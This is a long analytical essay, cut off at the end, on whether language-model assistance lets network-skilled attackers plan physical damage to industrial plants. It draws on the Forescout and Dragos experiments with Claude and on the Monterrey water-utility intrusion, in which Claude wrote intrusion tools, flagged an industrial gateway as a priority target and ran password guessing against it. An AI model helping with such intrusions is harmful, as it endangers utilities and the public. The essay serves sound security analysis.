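# Whether AI assistance gives network-skilled attackers the plant knowledge they lack

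## What network specialists know and what plant engineers know

A cyberattack on an industrial plant uses computers to disturb physical equipment such as pumps, valves or circuit breakers. It requires skill at breaking into networks, which criminals and intelligence services practise every day, and an understanding of how the plant works, which engineers acquire through training and years on site. Few people have both. Security specialists have long argued that intruders' ignorance of engineering is one of the main reasons physically damaging attacks are rare. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now answer engineering questions, read technical documents and operate software. Specialists disagree about whether that help can make up for attackers' lack of engineering knowledge.

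### One pumping station, seen twice

Water loses pressure as it travels uphill and over long distances, so utilities build booster pump stations to restore it. Wright and Lampe (2024) describe a small fictional utility that runs several such stations in *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook*, a training exercise from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States. Each station also doses the water with chemicals to keep it within health limits. The utility's few staff each do several jobs, and they may drive one or two hours to reach a remote station because nobody can monitor or run it from a distance. A grant now allows the utility to control the stations remotely through a cloud service.

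The utility's billing system and email are information technology (IT), the computers and networks that handle data. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment, such as the utility's pumps. The main kind of OT is the industrial control system (ICS), which consists of the controllers, software and networks that run an industrial process.

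The basic mechanism of such a system is the control loop, which the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes in general form. At a station like this one, a sensor measures the water pressure. A controller compares the reading with a target value, the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, here the pump's motor. The pressure changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats. The controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that does little except repeatedly read its inputs, run its program and send commands.

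Staff who oversee many sites use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software for monitoring and controlling plants from a central screen. Some plants also have a safety system, separate equipment with its own sensors and logic that shuts the process down when a measurement crosses a preset limit. NIST says the most formal kind is found in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. Water stations are more likely to rely on simpler mechanical and electrical protections.

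*Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides* (Lampe and Wright, 2024) begins by reviewing the plan for remote control as a network specialist would. The software vendor issues regular patches and can list the components in its product. The cloud company has hosted critical services before. Traffic between the cloud and the station is encrypted, and the utility logs it. The proposal looks good on all these points.

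The engineers assume that an attacker has already defeated all those measures, and ask what the worst result could be. They conclude that it is damage to the pumps, which would put the station out of service for 18 months. They worry much less about an intruder leaving all the pumps on or all of them off, because staff would go to the stations and run them by hand, and the utility predicts very little loss. The IT side ranks losing sight or control of the station as the most serious effect of tampered data, whereas the utility can tolerate a stoppage of less than a day more easily than broken equipment. The engineers therefore prefer a protection that works by physics, has no network connection, and that a person can check by looking at it, which is an odd choice from an IT point of view.

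Many IT habits fail in a plant for similar reasons. NIST notes that restarting a machine, a routine fix in an office, may be unacceptable where a process has to run continuously, and that owners must often plan outages days or weeks ahead. Plant equipment typically stays in service for 10 to 15 years, against three to five for office computers. Control engineers, not IT staff, usually manage the control network. NIST adds that OT experts often have to consult experts in the particular physical process to understand the possible physical effects. This matters for attackers as much as for defenders, because even a specialist in industrial controllers may not know how the water will behave.

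### Why access is not damage

The standard account of how attacks on plants unfold is *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. It adapts a model that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin devised for intrusions into office networks, mainly by adding a second stage.

Stage 1 is intrusion and learning. The attackers research the target, prepare their tools, break in, secure their access and collect information as they explore. This is close to an ordinary breach or spying operation. A network-skilled attacker, someone competent at intruding into IT networks but untrained in control or process engineering, knows how to do most of it. Stage 1 ends when the attackers can reach the control system.

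In Stage 2, the attackers have to work out what to do at the plant. They develop a capability for that particular installation, test it on similar or identically configured equipment, and then deliver it. Assante and Lee expect most of the development to take place away from the plant, using stolen data, so defenders have little chance of seeing it, and a long time may pass between the stages. For an ambitious effect, the attackers may need to buy the physical equipment to test on. A language model does not obviously help them get that equipment, even if it helps with the design work.

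Access can still be harmful under this model. Attackers can skip most of Stage 1 if a plant's controllers sit directly on the internet, or if they have already stolen the information they need from a supplier. An intruder can also disrupt a control network by accident while exploring it. Assante and Lee rank disrupting a control system as much easier than manipulating a process in a designed way. Manipulating it while keeping the option to do it again is harder still. An attacker with access therefore needs little more to cause a stoppage, but far more to cause deliberate, predictable physical harm. Much of the disagreement about AI arises because some people are thinking of stoppages and others of deliberate physical harm.

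Assante and Lee say little about how attackers get from stolen files to a working plan. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi took up that part of the problem in their 2017 paper, *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*. They coined the term "process comprehension" for what attackers must acquire, and defined it as an understanding of the characteristics and components of a system, physical as well as computational, that are responsible for the safe delivery of its service. In practice, someone has process comprehension of a plant if they understand it well enough to predict how a change to its controls will affect the water, the alarms and the people on duty. Green and colleagues worked on a small laboratory rig of tanks, pumps and valves, far simpler than a real plant, and even there no single device held all the information needed to understand the process.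 They also point out that attackers who disrupt a plant can't hide the physical effects the way data thieves can erase logs, and that the plant's staff will notice and respond.

### Four layers of plant knowledge

Idaho National Laboratory's *Building An Industrial Cybersecurity Workforce* (2021) reports on a group of 14 practitioners who identified six fields of industrial knowledge that cybersecurity courses normally leave out, among them industrial operations and processes, and instrumentation and control. Their list covers what defenders should learn. For judging what AI might add to a network specialist's skills, it is more useful to sort the missing knowledge into four layers, according to how specific it is and where a person could get it.

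**Recognising industrial equipment** means telling which machines on a network are industrial and why they matter, such as noticing that one address among several hundred leads to the pumps. Almost all of this knowledge is in public product catalogues, manuals and handbooks like NIST's. A patient outsider could learn it by reading, and AI would mostly save them time.

**Handling controllers.** A person with this skill can read and change what a PLC does, using the manufacturer's software and the protocols (agreed message formats) in which industrial devices communicate. Some of this knowledge is public because some protocols are open standards, but the rest is private because other protocols belong to one manufacturer. The skill also takes practice. Green and colleagues found that a controller program taken from an engineer's own computer may include titles and comments that explain it, while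 the same kind of program without them is extremely difficult to analyse unless other documents supply the missing information.

Skill with controllers is different from understanding the process they control, though the two are easily confused. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on real controllers, records separately whether a controller accepted a change, whether the change touched anything the process uses, and whether the physical effect lasted. A person could get every change accepted without ever producing a lasting physical effect. Sean McBride, who runs Idaho State University's degree programme in industrial cybersecurity, made the same point about teaching. In an article by Steven Aliano, he called it a gross oversimplification to think that telling security students what PLCs are will solve the problem.

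**Understanding a type of process.** All water networks have something in common, as do all boilers, all substations and all distillation columns. Textbooks and official guidance cover how each type behaves and fails. EPA's *Sewers, Force Main* (2000) lists devices for controlling pressure surges among the key elements of the pressurised pipes that carry sewage away from pumps, so a careful reader learns that designers expect surges in such pipes. Public text is less good at conveying the judgement needed to estimate how severe a disturbance would be, how quickly it would develop, and which protection would act before it did any harm. Green and colleagues say that people often learn about plant processes and control systems through hands-on work in real facilities. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of public technical writing, so their help could matter most at this layer,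 but this is also where fluent textbook knowledge is hardest to tell from an engineer's judgement.

**Knowing the site.** The last layer is knowledge of the particular plant's design limits, safety systems and operators' habits. Most of the written information about these is in private documents. In guidance for plant owners, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) counts diagrams, configurations, logs and working procedures as OT information. Some of these contain facts that appear nowhere else. For instance, an engineering diagram may show a one-way valve that physically stops water from flowing back but doesn't appear in the controller's program.

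Attackers can still obtain some private information about a plant. Wright and Lampe warn that public tenders, job advertisements and press photographs reveal plant details, and their fictional utility must publish a summary of its grant proposal. Assante and Lee observe that a significant amount of information about the process sits on office networks, where a network-skilled attacker already knows how to work. A language model will not have learned a plant's unpublished drawings from public text, but it can read them if someone supplies them.

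Even a complete set of stolen documents might mislead an attacker. *Maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, from the British cyber security agency NCSC, urges owners to establish an accurate and current record of their own systems, which suggests that a fair number do not have one. Some facts about a site can be learned only from its staff or on the plant floor. At the fictional utility, chemical dosing is still analogue and its controls work only at the equipment itself, so an intruder who knew water stations in general might base a plan on equipment that the network does not reach. The intruder also does not know how operators will respond. Wright (2026), in *Testimony of Virginia Wright*, told a committee of the US Congress that water utilities have been very successful at limiting the consequences of cyberattacks by switching to manual operation,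 so a plan that ignores operators will predict the wrong result.

### What "closing the gap" would mean

The disputed claim is that AI assistance enables people with network skill but no engineering training to plan a deliberate physical effect that they could not have planned without it. Complete novices are a different case, because a model that taught a beginner to break into an office network would increase the number of people who get through Stage 1 without showing whether any of them could get through Stage 2.

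A plan may satisfy an experienced engineer on paper and still fail because the drawings were out of date, a valve stuck, or an operator grew suspicious. Evidence that AI improves plans therefore does not show that the plans would work. An attacker without AI still has search engines, manuals and possibly a friend in the trade, so the relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI access than comparable people do without it.

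There are three quite different ways in which AI might close the gap, and people often argue as though they were one.

- AI teaches the person. After some period of study with a model, the attacker understands the process and could explain it with the model switched off.
- AI advises the person. The attacker stays ignorant but gets usable answers on request. This works only as far as the attacker knows what to ask, supplies the right facts about the site, and can notice when an answer is wrong.
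- AI does the work itself. An agent, meaning an AI model that uses tools and acts over many steps, investigates the system and acts on it, and the person supplies little more than access and a goal.

Zhou and colleagues test the last of these. They give an agent a network connection to a controller, a description of the process and an objective, but withhold the controller's program and the list of what its variables mean. The test does not depend on any human's understanding, so a high score would not show that AI teaches its users about plants. Likewise, agents could still be harmful even if a trial found that people learned nothing from a chatbot.

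There are three current views. The first is that plant knowledge still has to come from engineers, because it takes years to acquire. *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, an August 2026 article in Help Net Security, calls this knowledge the scarce ingredient, though it also says AI is beginning to supply it. The second view is that language models already do the engineer's part or soon will. Its supporters can cite a finding by the security company Dragos, which Wright relayed to Congress, that AI can make OT more visible to intruders who are already inside an IT network. That finding concerns recognising equipment, which is the shallowest of the four layers. The third view is that attackers seldom need an engineer, because weak passwords and control panels open to the internet let them cause trouble at plants they do not understand.

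## The view that plant knowledge still has to come from engineers

The most careful case for this view predates chatbots. In a 2017 paper, Green and colleagues objected to security researchers' habit of describing industrial systems as easy targets for low-skilled attackers. They accepted that industrial devices and protocols are poorly protected, and that an intruder can cause crude disruption without knowing much. But they disputed that it is easy to carry out a targeted attack, which changes a physical process in a chosen way without anyone noticing. They found it hard to believe that someone with few resources and only public hacking tools would know enough to do this.

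Green and colleagues' evidence is a demonstration on their own laboratory rig. They worked through two ways of making a water tank overflow without the operators noticing. Network specialists know the basic technique well and can find free tools for it. Most of the effort came earlier, when the researchers had to work out which entry in the controller's memory stood for which valve, pump or sensor. They describe this kind of matching as among the most time-consuming tasks in understanding a process. They also had to learn how the tank was monitored, because a second sensor reported to remote operators through separate equipment, and an intruder who had studied only the local controls would have alerted them. They concluded that conventional IT skills are insufficient for such an attack, and that an attacker without detailed knowledge is unlikely to achieve more than disruption that staff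 detect immediately.

The demonstration shows how much information even a toy process demands, but not that an outsider would fail to get it, because the researchers knew the rig and nobody without engineering training attempted the task. According to the paper, ordinary intrusion tools will reach many of the useful files, and the hard part is piecing the information together and understanding it. In 2017 only a person could do that. A language model can now at least attempt it, so the paper's conclusion holds today only if there are other reasons why a model's help would not be enough.

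### Why reading is not enough

People who hold this view argue first that some plant knowledge is never written down. An operator may know that one pump has run badly since its last repair, that the night shift ignores a certain alarm, or that staff have worked a supposedly automatic valve by hand for years. Nobody records these facts because everyone who needs them already knows them, so a model cannot have learned them from text and an intruder cannot find them in stolen files. Knowledge of a type of process, the third layer, is also partly unwritten. But textbooks, handbooks and accident reports contain a good deal of engineering judgement, and a model trained on them may have picked up a fair second-hand version of it. The unwritten part of this layer is therefore probably smaller than engineers tend to assume, while the unwritten part of the fourth layer, knowledge of the particular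 plant, has not shrunk.

Plants also differ from one another. Green and colleagues point out that two water treatment works may do the same job at different scales, which changes the process design, and that equipment, age and settings vary as well. An attacker could use the same techniques at each plant but would have to acquire process comprehension again every time. Green and colleagues make an exception for simple attacks on a device that one organisation has installed at all its sites. In IT, by contrast, a flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of companies at once. If every plant requires its own study, the number of plants at risk depends on how many people can do the studying. AI could increase the number at risk by reducing the work each study takes, even if every plant still had to be studied.

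A wrong guess can also expose the intruder. If a disturbance is too small, nothing happens. If it is large enough to bring a measurement near a dangerous value, a safety system may shut the process down before anything breaks, or an alarm may send an operator to look. The intruder then has a stoppage instead of the intended damage, and the plant's staff have a reason to search the network. Green and colleagues add that the earlier information-gathering can itself be noisy enough to detect. Intruders in office networks learn largely by trial and error, since a failed attempt often leaves only an unread log entry. Trial and error is much riskier on a live process, though this matters less to an intruder who would be satisfied with a stoppage.

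### The attacker cannot check the answer

An attacker who cannot experiment on the target could practise on a copy, which is why Assante and Lee expected ambitious groups to buy equipment. Most people have no water works to practise on, so a network specialist who asks a model for a plan has to trust the answer without testing it.

Suppose the model estimates that a disturbance would damage a pump within a few minutes. A control engineer would want to know the make of pump, what protects it and which protection acts first, and would probably notice if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. To a network specialist, a wrong figure with a plausible explanation would look much the same as a right one. Network specialists can cope with a model's mistakes in their own field because faulty code usually fails when they run it, and a copy of the target software is often cheap or free. Asking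 the model to review its own plan may catch some mistakes, but the specialist cannot judge the second answer any better than the first.

Even people who are paid to check AI output often don't check it. At S4x26, an industrial security conference held in Miami in February 2026, Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace described analysts who accept AI output without verifying it against conditions in the plant, according to the trade publication IIoT World. She was talking about defenders, who can ask the plant's engineers more easily than attackers can.

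The ZionSiphon malware, written to disrupt Israeli desalination plants, looks like the work of attackers who could not check what a language model told them about the plants. Darktrace thought a working version could have done real damage, Help Net Security reported of the company's April 2026 analysis. Dragos disputes this in *ZionSiphon*, calling the malware a poor attempt to generate an OT weapon with a language model. The program was supposed to confirm that it had reached a desalination plant by looking for certain software and folders, but their names are fictional, and Dragos thinks a model probably guessed them. Anyone who had used the control computers at such a plant would have had a good chance of noticing. Dragos estimates that a usable version would take "easily months of effort" researching desalination and the particular victim, and probably a break-in to collect the information.

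ZionSiphon is weaker evidence than it first appears. Dragos also found errors in parts of the program that have nothing to do with water, including the routine for spreading by USB stick. The people who wrote it may simply have been bad at writing malware, in which case we can learn little from the episode about what a competent intruder would do with the same model. The role of a language model is also inferred from the code, since nobody has identified the people who wrote it or seen them at work.

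Software can do some of the checking. *Real Package, Wrong Controller* (2026) concerns automatic audits that check PLC code written by language models for mismatches between the manufacturer and the protocol. Such errors belong to the layer of handling controllers, so a program can look for them without any information about the equipment being controlled. Errors about the process are harder to catch this way. *RISK* (2026) describes a tool that audits plants for disturbances that staff would detect too late to recover from. A language model proposes scenarios with approximate numbers, and the tool compares them with the limits of the process and runs the acceptable ones on a simulated controller. These checks depend on an accurate description of the process, which somebody has to supply. An attacker could ask a model to build the simulation as well, but would then need a way to tell whether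 it behaves like the plant.

The argument has a gap, because a correct answer works whether or not the attacker can verify it. If models were right nine times in ten about how processes behave, an attacker who did not mind failing could act on their answers without checking them and often succeed. Being unable to check is a serious deterrent to a government that has spent a year getting into one power station and will have one chance, but much less of one to a reckless group with access to several small utilities. It also deters everyone less as models become more accurate.

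### What happened when two sets of experts tried

Jimmy Wylie, a malware analyst at Dragos who also wrote the company's post on ZionSiphon, tested how much AI assistants help with building industrial malware, using FrostyGoop as the template. According to Dragos' *Understanding ICS Malware* (2025), the company discovered FrostyGoop in 2024, and the malware played a part in an attack that disrupted heating to hundreds of apartment buildings.

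In a post from October 2025, Wylie (2026) asked how much AI knows about industrial protocols, whether it really lowers the barrier to entry, and, if it doesn't, whether the fault is in the AI or in how the person uses it. Wylie also asked whether AI saves time or solves some problems while creating others. By December, Wylie had spent "a couple months arguing with Claude and Copilot" while building variants for two industrial protocols, Modbus and DNP3, and had kept detailed notes on what worked. Few people have more relevant experience, since Wylie had been lead analyst on several landmark pieces of industrial malware, including the first to target safety systems.

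Those posts give the aims of the talk but not its results, because they all predate it. Dragos (2026) scheduled the talk, "Building FrostyGoop With the Help of AI", for 24 February. IIoT World, which attended the conference and used AI tools to help summarise it, reported that the assistants sped up development but did not reduce the expertise needed. It said they struggled with the details of DNP3, and that producing malware that could disrupt a physical process still required someone who could build a test installation, understand the target and engineer the malware for that environment.

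That is a second-hand summary of a half-hour talk, and the article wrongly calls DNP3 proprietary. DNP3 is a published standard, so secrecy does not explain the assistants' trouble with it. A more capable model, or the same model given the standard, might do better. Another talk at the conference supports this possibility. Rashi Sharma of Panasonic presented a system that helps IT-trained analysts understand industrial network traffic by having a model look things up in the protocol standards, because models that rely on memory tend to invent details.

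The security company Forescout reported the other experiment in September 2026. Its researchers already had an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that let them run their own instructions on one model of PLC. They wanted to know whether AI could adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer and then extend it into a tool for controlling the device remotely. They gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the existing exploit, the second controller's internal software and a real controller to test on.

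The adaptation worked with a lot of help from a researcher, who steered Claude away from dead ends, corrected false leads, helped it interpret the controller's software and pointed it to the flaw's location. Several sessions ran out of room before Claude found the cause of the failures. The final stage of development cost $535.74 in model access and took a session of eight and a half hours, which the team spread across several days. Once its code was running on the controller, Claude produced two working variants in 12 minutes. The attempt to build the remote-control tool then permanently disabled the controller.

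Forescout concluded that the cost, difficulty and specialist knowledge required will make this kind of attack less attractive than easier ones for now. It conceded that the same researcher might have done the adaptation faster and more cheaply without AI, and with the controller still working at the end. But it expects the need for expert help to fall, and advises plant owners to stop dismissing flaws in OT devices as too hard to exploit.

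The ruined controller illustrates the point about checking. Claude could make progress because it had a real device to test and could learn from the crashes. The final mistake destroyed one piece of Forescout's laboratory equipment. At a working plant, it would have disabled a controller, perhaps stopped a process, and alerted staff that something was wrong. However, an attacker with a few spare controllers could make the same mistake in private, and a criminal gang or government could easily afford the loss of about $500.

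### How far this evidence goes

Both experiments were far more about handling controllers than understanding a physical process. Wylie wrote software that uses industrial protocols, and Forescout got a controller to run foreign code. Neither task required anyone to predict what water, steam or current would do next. IIoT World's statement that attackers must still understand the physical target may well be correct, but it reads as Wylie's professional judgement, and the published account describes no test of it. The two experiments therefore offer hardly any evidence on whether language models help with the third layer, where they might help most.

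Experts ran both experiments, which limits what the results show about less knowledgeable users. Forescout's researcher made corrections that a network specialist might not have been able to make, so someone who knew less would probably have done worse with the same model. But experts also have the least to gain from AI. Wylie already knew the protocols, and an assistant that merely saved Wylie some typing might teach a newcomer a great deal. Neither experiment included a comparable person working without AI, so neither measured how much AI improved performance. AI did not replace the expert in these two cases, but the experiments don't establish how much it would have helped someone else.

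Models have also advanced since these experiments. Wylie did the work in late 2025. Forescout began with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 when the first attempts failed. In the same report, it named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of frontier models already finding software flaws at scale, so its experiment did not represent the best models available even when the report was published. Forescout also provided more human guidance when it switched to Opus, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement was due to the model. Tests in which an agent works on a controller unaided, like that of Zhou and colleagues, are a better way to track model progress.

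Supporters of the view also appeal to the record of real attacks. Help Net Security contrasts ZionSiphon with an incident at an Israeli food producer, where an intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. The article attributes the difference to domain knowledge. It may be right, but its grounds for thinking that the intruder understood refrigeration are that the compressors broke. Someone who changed settings more or less at random could occasionally get the same result. (Its example of AI beginning to supply such knowledge is an intrusion in Monterrey, Mexico, in which a model picked out an industrial gateway for the attacker.)

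The rarity of physical attacks is similarly ambiguous. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites the security company Waterfall's count of 57 worldwide in 2025. Attackers' ignorance of engineering would help explain so low a number, but so would a lack of motive. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that organised criminals have little interest in causing physical harm because it is bad for business, while governments have to consider retaliation. If motive is the main reason, attacks could stay rare even after attackers gained the engineering knowledge, so their rarity now is poor evidence that attackers still lack it.

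### If the attacker has the plant's documents

The most direct reply to this view is that a model can read whatever an intruder steals. Green and colleagues partly concede this, since they accept that other documents can fill the gaps in an unlabelled controller program. Language models can combine documents quickly and cheaply. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, goes further in TechTarget, arguing that hacktivists, or anyone determined enough, can learn about a plant's control loops because models can take in technical drawings and process manuals from public sources.

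Dragos found that several state-aligned groups spent 2025 mapping control loops inside industrial networks and taking configuration and alarm files. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) says that such attackers no longer need to guess how a process behaves. Dragos said this change removed "the last practical barrier" between access and physical consequences.

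This seems to conflict with the results of Dragos's own analyst, but the two findings concern different people. The groups in the Dragos report divide their labour, with one team specialising in getting access and handing it to another that focuses on OT operations. They appear to get their plant knowledge from people who understand the equipment, and neither article credits AI with that part of their work. Stolen files are very valuable to a team like that, but this doesn't show that they are equally valuable to a network specialist with a chatbot.

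There are reasons to expect a plant's documents to be worth less to an attacker than an engineer's knowledge. Drawings may be out of date. Files of past readings show how the process behaves on ordinary days, but a plan to cause damage depends on how it behaves near its limits, where a well-run plant rarely operates. An engineer reading the same files might notice that the description of the safety system was missing and look for it. A model might also identify the omission if it had information about what the files should contain, and a careful user could ask it to list the gaps. But the user would have to judge whether the list was complete, and could not find out from the documents whether a valve had seized last winter.

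The reply refutes the claim that a model can't provide site knowledge, because a model can explain stolen files to someone who could not have followed them alone. But somebody still has to decide whether the documents match the plant and whether the predicted effect is realistic. For deliberate damage at a well-protected site, an engineer is much better placed to do this. The case for needing an engineer is considerably weaker at a small utility with few protections, where a rough prediction may be good enough.

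## The view that language models now supply the engineer's part

Language models can often roughly predict how a plant will behave, because engineers have published so much of what they know. Manufacturers publish equipment manuals, standards bodies publish protocols, and investigators publish accident reports. People who hold this view conclude that models trained on such text already contain most of the first three layers of plant knowledge. They expect attackers to get the fourth, knowledge of the particular site, by stealing documents and having a model explain them.

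Outsiders could always have read the same books, but it was slow work. A network specialist who finds an unfamiliar product name on a server has to identify the product, find its manual, and learn the vocabulary needed to understand it. A model gives an immediate answer in terms the asker already knows. Someone who has never seen a control loop can ask how it resembles software that adds servers when a website gets busy, and then ask where the comparison fails. An engineer could explain it just as well, but few attackers know one they can safely ask.

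An attacker also needs to know much less than an engineer. Engineers train for years to keep a plant running safely through bad weather, worn parts and tight budgets, whereas someone who wants to damage it needs to understand only one way it can fail, and accident reports and safety handbooks are largely about failure. This is a good reply to the claim that plant knowledge takes years to acquire, but it is incomplete, because plant designers read the same reports and add protections against the failures described in them. An attacker who learns about a failure from a textbook will often face a device built to prevent it. Finding out whether that device is present and working at a given plant requires site knowledge, which textbooks do not contain.

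### Who holds the view

Kyle Alspach (2026) interviewed several practitioners for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, an article in CRN, a trade publication for companies that sell and install technology. Harry Thomas, founder and chief technology officer of the OT security firm Frenos, states the view most directly. He says AI lets hackers acquire knowledge that they might once have had to learn from an engineer who understood the system. Samuel Linares, who leads OT cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, goes further, saying that models can guide even a person who knows nothing about OT into doing "very dangerous things".

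Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security argues that some industrial systems were seldom worth studying because they are so rare that an attacker could never reuse the work. He now puts the cost at "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". He surely doesn't mean the figure literally, since Forescout's experiment cost far more, but his argument holds as long as the cost is falling.

The fourth practitioner, Doc McConnell of Finite State, used to be a branch chief at CISA, the US government's cyber security agency. McConnell expects AI mainly to increase the number and speed of ordinary attacks, and says that much of what happens in OT requires nothing particularly novel. That is a reason to worry about AI even if attackers learn no engineering from it, so McConnell only partly supports Thomas and Linares.

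Katell Thielemann of Gartner, a research and advisory firm, told TechTarget that corporate security chiefs should learn about control loops because attackers are doing so. In the same article, Paddy Harrington of Forrester said that larger criminal groups are already adapting open-source models for cyberattacks and can use the record of past OT attacks to work out what to do. If Harrington is right, a commercial developer could not stop these groups by refusing requests or closing accounts. The article gives no example of such a model helping anyone plan an attack on a plant.

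All six work for companies that sell protection against this threat or advice about it. They may still be right, and people who test industrial systems for a living are well placed to notice a change. But they are offering professional judgement, and the Monterrey intrusion, which Alspach uses to illustrate it, supports much less than Linares claims. Frenos and the consultancy Booz Allen have also tested models on industrial systems, and those tests are better evidence than an interview.

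### Tools for well-documented controllers

A warning from five US agencies gives the view some support on the second layer, handling controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, August 2026) reports that attackers were using AI to write tools for this widely used family of PLCs. It says the attackers worked from public information and disguised the tools as legitimate monitoring software. Their targets included American water, energy, chemical and food facilities. The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working tools of this kind.

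This seems to conflict with the experience of Wylie and Forescout, who found that AI assistants needed a lot of expert help. The likely explanation is that much more has been written about some controllers than about others. Forescout's researchers asked Claude to work out the internals of a particular device from its software. The attackers in the government warning were using known weaknesses and free, published code for communicating with a very common make of controller. If models learn about controllers from public text, they should help most with the equipment people have written most about, which seems to be the pattern here.

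The agencies judged that the attackers were probably still doing reconnaissance and preparing for later disruption, and they described the damage as possible. They did not name the attackers or say how much the attackers knew beforehand, so the reduction in expertise is an official assessment, not a measured comparison. The tools also would not supply the third layer, an understanding of the process behind the controller.

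### What attackers take from plants

People who hold this view can point to what intruders have been stealing as a source of knowledge about the site. The main example is the control-loop mapping that Dragos described in its annual industrial threat report, released on 17 February 2026. Mapping a loop means working out which sensors, controllers and actuators belong together, and what operators see when something changes.

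Dragos' *Launched*, a summary of the annual report, describes what three of these groups did. KAMACITE surveyed industrial devices in the United States between March and July 2025. It targeted operators' screens, motor drives, meters and remote gateways together, as someone interested in the whole control loop would. VOLTZITE used engineers' workstations to copy configuration files and alarm data, and investigated what causes a process to stop. AZURITE took similar files, which Dragos considers useful only for disrupting operations.

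A model could combine files like these with its general knowledge to understand a particular plant. A list of alarms, for example, records which conditions the plant's engineers consider abnormal. A network specialist may understand little of it, but a model trained on text about the same type of process can explain most of it.

Some of the groups in the report have little need for a model's explanations. Dragos describes KAMACITE and its partner ELECTRUM, which caused power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, as the world's most experienced groups at disrupting infrastructure. Nobody has reported a network specialist using such files with a chatbot's help.

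The security company Kaspersky has suggested another way for site knowledge to reach attackers. According to Help Net Security, it believes that industrial firms are asking public models about their OT problems, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that builds up there. For that to happen, a developer would have to train a later model on those conversations, or someone would have to steal them. Kaspersky's concern is therefore a forecast about how companies will handle data, and is weak evidence of what attackers can do now.

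### The intrusion at Monterrey

The closest thing to a real case occurred in January 2026 at the water and drainage utility for metropolitan Monterrey, Mexico. It was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Gambit Security, a young security company, recovered a large amount of the attacker's material. It published a first account on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Gambit asked Dragos to examine the material about the utility.

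Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an attacker who used two commercial AI systems for different jobs. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and repaired them when they failed. Its main tool ran to 17,000 lines of code and used only publicly known techniques, but Dragos thought Claude had done days or weeks of development in hours. OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, said the OpenAI models produced thousands of reports telling the human operator which internal targets to attack next, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*.

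Once inside the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to explore it and gather information, but did not ask about industrial equipment. Claude identified an industrial gateway on one of the servers it found. This software passes data between the plant and the office and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* adds that Claude rated the gateway as high-value because of its importance to national infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target. All this happened within hours of the attacker entering the network.

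A single password protected the gateway's web page. Claude read the vendor's documentation, put together lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated guesses, all of which failed. The attacker then went back to stealing data from other systems. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system or learned anything about how the plant was operating.

Published accounts disagree on some details. Dragos counts 11 government organisations besides the utility, while Live Science, following Gambit, gives nine agencies. Live Science attributes the campaign to a small group, while Dragos describes a single unknown adversary. More importantly, the accounts differ on who chose to attack the gateway. Help Net Security says the attacker instructed Claude to do it, but SecurityWeek says Claude recommended and directed the attack. If the attacker gave the order, Claude's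 unprompted contribution was to identify the gateway and explain why it mattered.

The evidence for the intrusion itself is fairly good. Anthropic investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, which it probably would not have done if it had found nothing. SC Media noted that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed reports that attackers had breached their systems, but neither body runs the utility. Gambit and Dragos, which also investigated, both stood to gain from a striking story, so their findings deserve more weight than their headlines. Gambit had just announced $61 million in funding, and Dragos sells the kind of OT monitoring that it advises utilities to adopt after the attack. On one page Dragos advertises the case as the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment, although its analysts describe an attempt that never got past the login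 page.

### Which layers Claude supplied

Claude clearly supplied the first layer, recognising industrial equipment. It picked one server out of a large office network, identified the product and explained its connection to the plant. Searching for the product's name online would probably have revealed the same thing within minutes, but the attacker was looking for data to steal and would first have had to notice the name and wonder about it. Claude saved the attacker some reading, but it also drew attention to a target the attacker had not been looking for. Help Net Security called the attack itself worthless but considered Claude's identification of the target valuable.

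The attack hardly involved the second layer. The target was a gateway, not a controller, and guessing the password to a web page is an ordinary IT technique, whatever lies behind the page. Claude read documentation about an industrial product, but it was looking for likely passwords. Neither Claude nor the attacker sent a command to a PLC or read a controller's program.

The Monterrey case offers no evidence about the third and fourth layers. Nobody asked Claude what would happen to the water if a pump stopped, and it never saw the plant's drawings, alarms or readings. It might have explained them well or badly if the password had been weaker. Neither the failed login nor Claude's recognition of the gateway shows whether it had process knowledge.

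### Two statements from Dragos

Dragos drew two seemingly contradictory conclusions from the case. The first is that AI reduces how much an attacker needs to know about OT. *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* states this most bluntly: "The adversary had no meaningful OT knowledge. The AI provided it." The second, in *AI in the Breach*, is that "current AI models do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities".

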